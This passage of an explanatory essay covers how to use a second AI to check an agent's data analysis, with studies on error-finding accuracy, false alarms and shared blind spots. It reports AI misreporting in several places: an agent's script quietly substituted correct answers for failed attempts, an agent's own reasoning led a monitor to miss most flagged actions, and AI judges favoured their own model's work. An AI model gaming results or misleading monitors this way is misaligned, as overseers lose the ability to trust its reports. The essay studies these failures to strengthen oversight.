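Tests on real errors have given less impressive results, though with older models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 published errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and no leading model of 2025 found more than about a fifth of them. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), Toda asked models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to check economic theory papers containing errors that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error "without substantial human guidance", according to the abstract, as quoted in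 Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026).

Toda's test included only four papers, and checking a proof differs from checking a data analysis. But Toda knew where the errors were and could steer the models towards them, which a head teacher can't do.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The audit supposedly covered 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that nearly all of them received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

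Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the claimed errors in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 simulation of how heavy elements built up in galaxies over time. According to the audit, the simulation matched observations only if one mixed different calibrations of the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's description of the match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. The audit's "correct" version was barely readable and relied too heavily on one calibration, which astrophysicists generally avoid using alone.

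Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's mistakes. Torrey examined only a few, too few to estimate what share of the 872 are real errors. Still, those few show that a long list of "major errors" can include disputes about wording, and that someone without Torrey's training could not tell which ones they were.

Other checkers have been right more often. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a checker using GPT-5 had flagged in machine-learning papers, and confirmed 83.2% of them. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes were real in all five.

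The difference is probably due in part to the kind of objection. The GPT-5 checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a claim that contradicted the reported results, and a mathematician can check a disputed step in a proof. But whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgment. A user will therefore get more reliable objections by asking the checker to list demonstrable errors separately from debatable choices.

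### Why alarms mislead when most work is sound

Precision also depends on what share of the analyses are faulty. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 analyses and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| Faulty analyses | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row, five out of six alarms are false. A pass becomes more reliable as faults become rarer. When 100 of the 1,000 analyses are faulty, the checker passes 820, and only ten of those (1.2%) are faulty.

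A benchmark with many planted errors can make a checker's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), researchers built artificial scientific datasets in which 15% of the records were wrong. An AI audit found 72% of the errors and flagged 2.5% of the clean records, so 84% of the records it flagged were wrong. If only 2% of the records had been wrong and the audit had flagged wrong and clean records at the same rates, that share would have been about 37%.

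False alarms may become a bigger problem as analysts start to check their own drafts with AI. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports major errors in 5.95% of 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.46%) from August and September. Because the second figure rests on two papers, the true drop could be smaller or larger. If the drop is real, a larger share of the errors a checker flags in the newer papers will be false alarms.

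The head teacher doesn't know how often agents get analyses like this one wrong, so an alarm from the second AI is a reason to test a specific claim before anyone changes the analysis.

### Reading the paper or running the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies with code and data, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The journal produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

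Some of its referees, also agents, read only the text. They assessed two versions of each of 16 drafts, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw corrected.

| | Flawed draft | Corrected draft |
|---|---|---|
| Referee raised the objection | 11 | 10 |
| Referee did not raise it | 5 | 6 |

The referees caught the flaw in 69% of the bad drafts, but they made the same complaint about 63% of the good ones, so the complaint did little to tell the two apart. The good drafts were corrected versions that disclosed the limitation, and the referees treated the disclosure as the fault. Acting on such reviews could lead an honest analyst to disclose less.

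Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into short programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The other 175 did not change it. Without these tests, a reader would have had little idea which criticisms mattered.

Reading the code helped too. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor looked at the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch in each between what the code did and what the paper claimed. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, which the paper's text would not have revealed.

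These results come from different tasks, so they don't give a single figure for how much a checker improves when it can run the code. Having the code may also not be enough. Ding and colleagues note that an agent that actually produced a number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave the same final files, and only a record of the run shows the difference.

However, the first agent's account of its own reasoning can mislead the checker, so more material is not always better. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI monitor flagged about 1% of an agent's actions when it saw the agent's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

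An agent that can run the code may still misinterpret the results. In the 936-agent study, 552 abstracts reported no significant effect, and in 68% of them the agent treated this as proof that no effect existed. A checker with the same habit would approve the claim "tutoring had no effect" for an estimate of +1 with an interval from −1.1 to 3.1, even though that interval includes effects large enough to make tutoring well worth paying for.

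### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second AI checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose an agent's work contains 36 errors and each of two checkers misses six of them. On average, one error gets past both checkers if their misses are independent, but all six do if they miss the same ones.

| How the misses overlap | Missed by the first checker | Of those, also missed by the second | Missed by both |
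|---|---|---|---|
| The misses are independent | 6 | 1 | 1 in 36 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 6 | 3 | 1 in 12 |
| Both fail on the same errors | 6 | 6 | 1 in 6 |

In the last row, the second checker adds nothing. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others.

Even checks that work in quite different ways can miss the same errors more often than they would by chance. On the artificial datasets in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, the AI audit caught 72% of the errors, and comparing each value with other reports of the same quantity caught 58%. If their misses had been independent, the two checks would together have caught 88% (1 − 0.28 × 0.42). They caught at most 81%, since that was the figure for all the project's checks combined.

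Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent study shared blind spots because many ran on the same families of models, and about two-thirds used Claude. Two copies of one model have even more in common than two models from the same family, so a second session with the same model could miss a faulty filter like the one in the Moorfields study.

A model may also be lenient with its own work. The AI judges in Bertran and colleagues' experiment and in *Into the Unknown* rated their own model's work highest, though that work may have been the best. A user can avoid this risk by choosing a checker from another developer.

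Additional checkers also add false alarms. If two checkers each independently flag 10% of sound analyses, together they will flag 19%. The extra alarms are manageable only if the user can test them quickly.

### Setting up the check

The evidence supports using a new session with another developer's model, so that the checker doesn't have the first agent's conversation and shares fewer of its habits. The checker needs the original spreadsheet, the written plan, the program and the execution log, and permission to run code on copies of the files.

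It should not see the first agent's explanation or hear which answer the school prefers. The log will usually contain the estimate, but it need not reveal that the staff hope for 3 points. The head teacher could write:

> Check whether this program carries out the attached plan correctly on the original spreadsheet. Run it. For each error you find, give the line of code and the pupils it affects, then correct only that error and report the estimate before and after. List debatable choices and limitations separately. If you find no errors, list what you tested.

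Once the checker has answered, the head teacher can give it the report and ask it to compare each claim with the log. In the software study, checking claims one at a time worked better than asking generally for problems.

Suppose the first agent dropped the leavers but handled the −99s correctly, and the checker returns four objections.

| Objection | How the head teacher can test it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
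| The program removes 20 pupils who had a place | Look for their names in the final table | They are missing, and restoring them changes +3 to +1. The error is real |
| The gain column contains two values of −99 | Sort the column in the final table | They are in the original file but not in the final table. False alarm |
| The analysis should adjust for starting scores | Compare the answer with the plan | The plan rules it out. With all pupils included, adjusting gives +2.3, so the governors should hear about it |
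| The number of pupils is small | Look at the confidence interval | The interval already reflects this. It is a limitation, not an error |

The head teacher can test all four without reading code because each one refers to particular pupils or a particular result. An objection like "the statistical approach lacks rigour" gives the head teacher nothing to look up. They should ask for a concrete case and, if the checker can't provide one, put the objection aside or take it to a statistician.

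Sending the objections back to the first agent with a request to fix everything is risky, because the agent may act on the false alarm and introduce a new error. Asking the two agents to discuss the objections until they agree is also risky, because agents that saw highly rated reports in the trading-data experiment mostly imitated them.

### Who checks the checker?

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare their problem to a familiar one in economics, where someone who delegates checking to a monitor then has to find out whether the monitor is any good. Adding a third AI to check the second would raise the same question about the third.

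Their solution of testing the checker on errors they already know about also works on a small scale. The head teacher can ask another agent to make several copies of the program with one known mistake in each, such as a filter that drops the leavers or a line that averages in the −99s. The head teacher can confirm that the mistakes are there by checking the row counts and the final table. The checker should also receive a copy that the head teacher has good reason to believe is correct, because a checker that objects to everything would find every planted mistake.

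A perfect score on such a small test is only modest evidence. A checker that finds 55% of errors like these would find all five planted ones about 5% of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). The test also covers only mistakes that the head teacher thought of, and the copies with planted errors may be easier to check than the real program.

A checker that has only the files can't detect some errors, such as a missed test that the office recorded as 0, or a plan that says the school drew lots when it actually gave places to pupils whose parents applied. The head teacher has to supply the correct facts or confirm them with the office.
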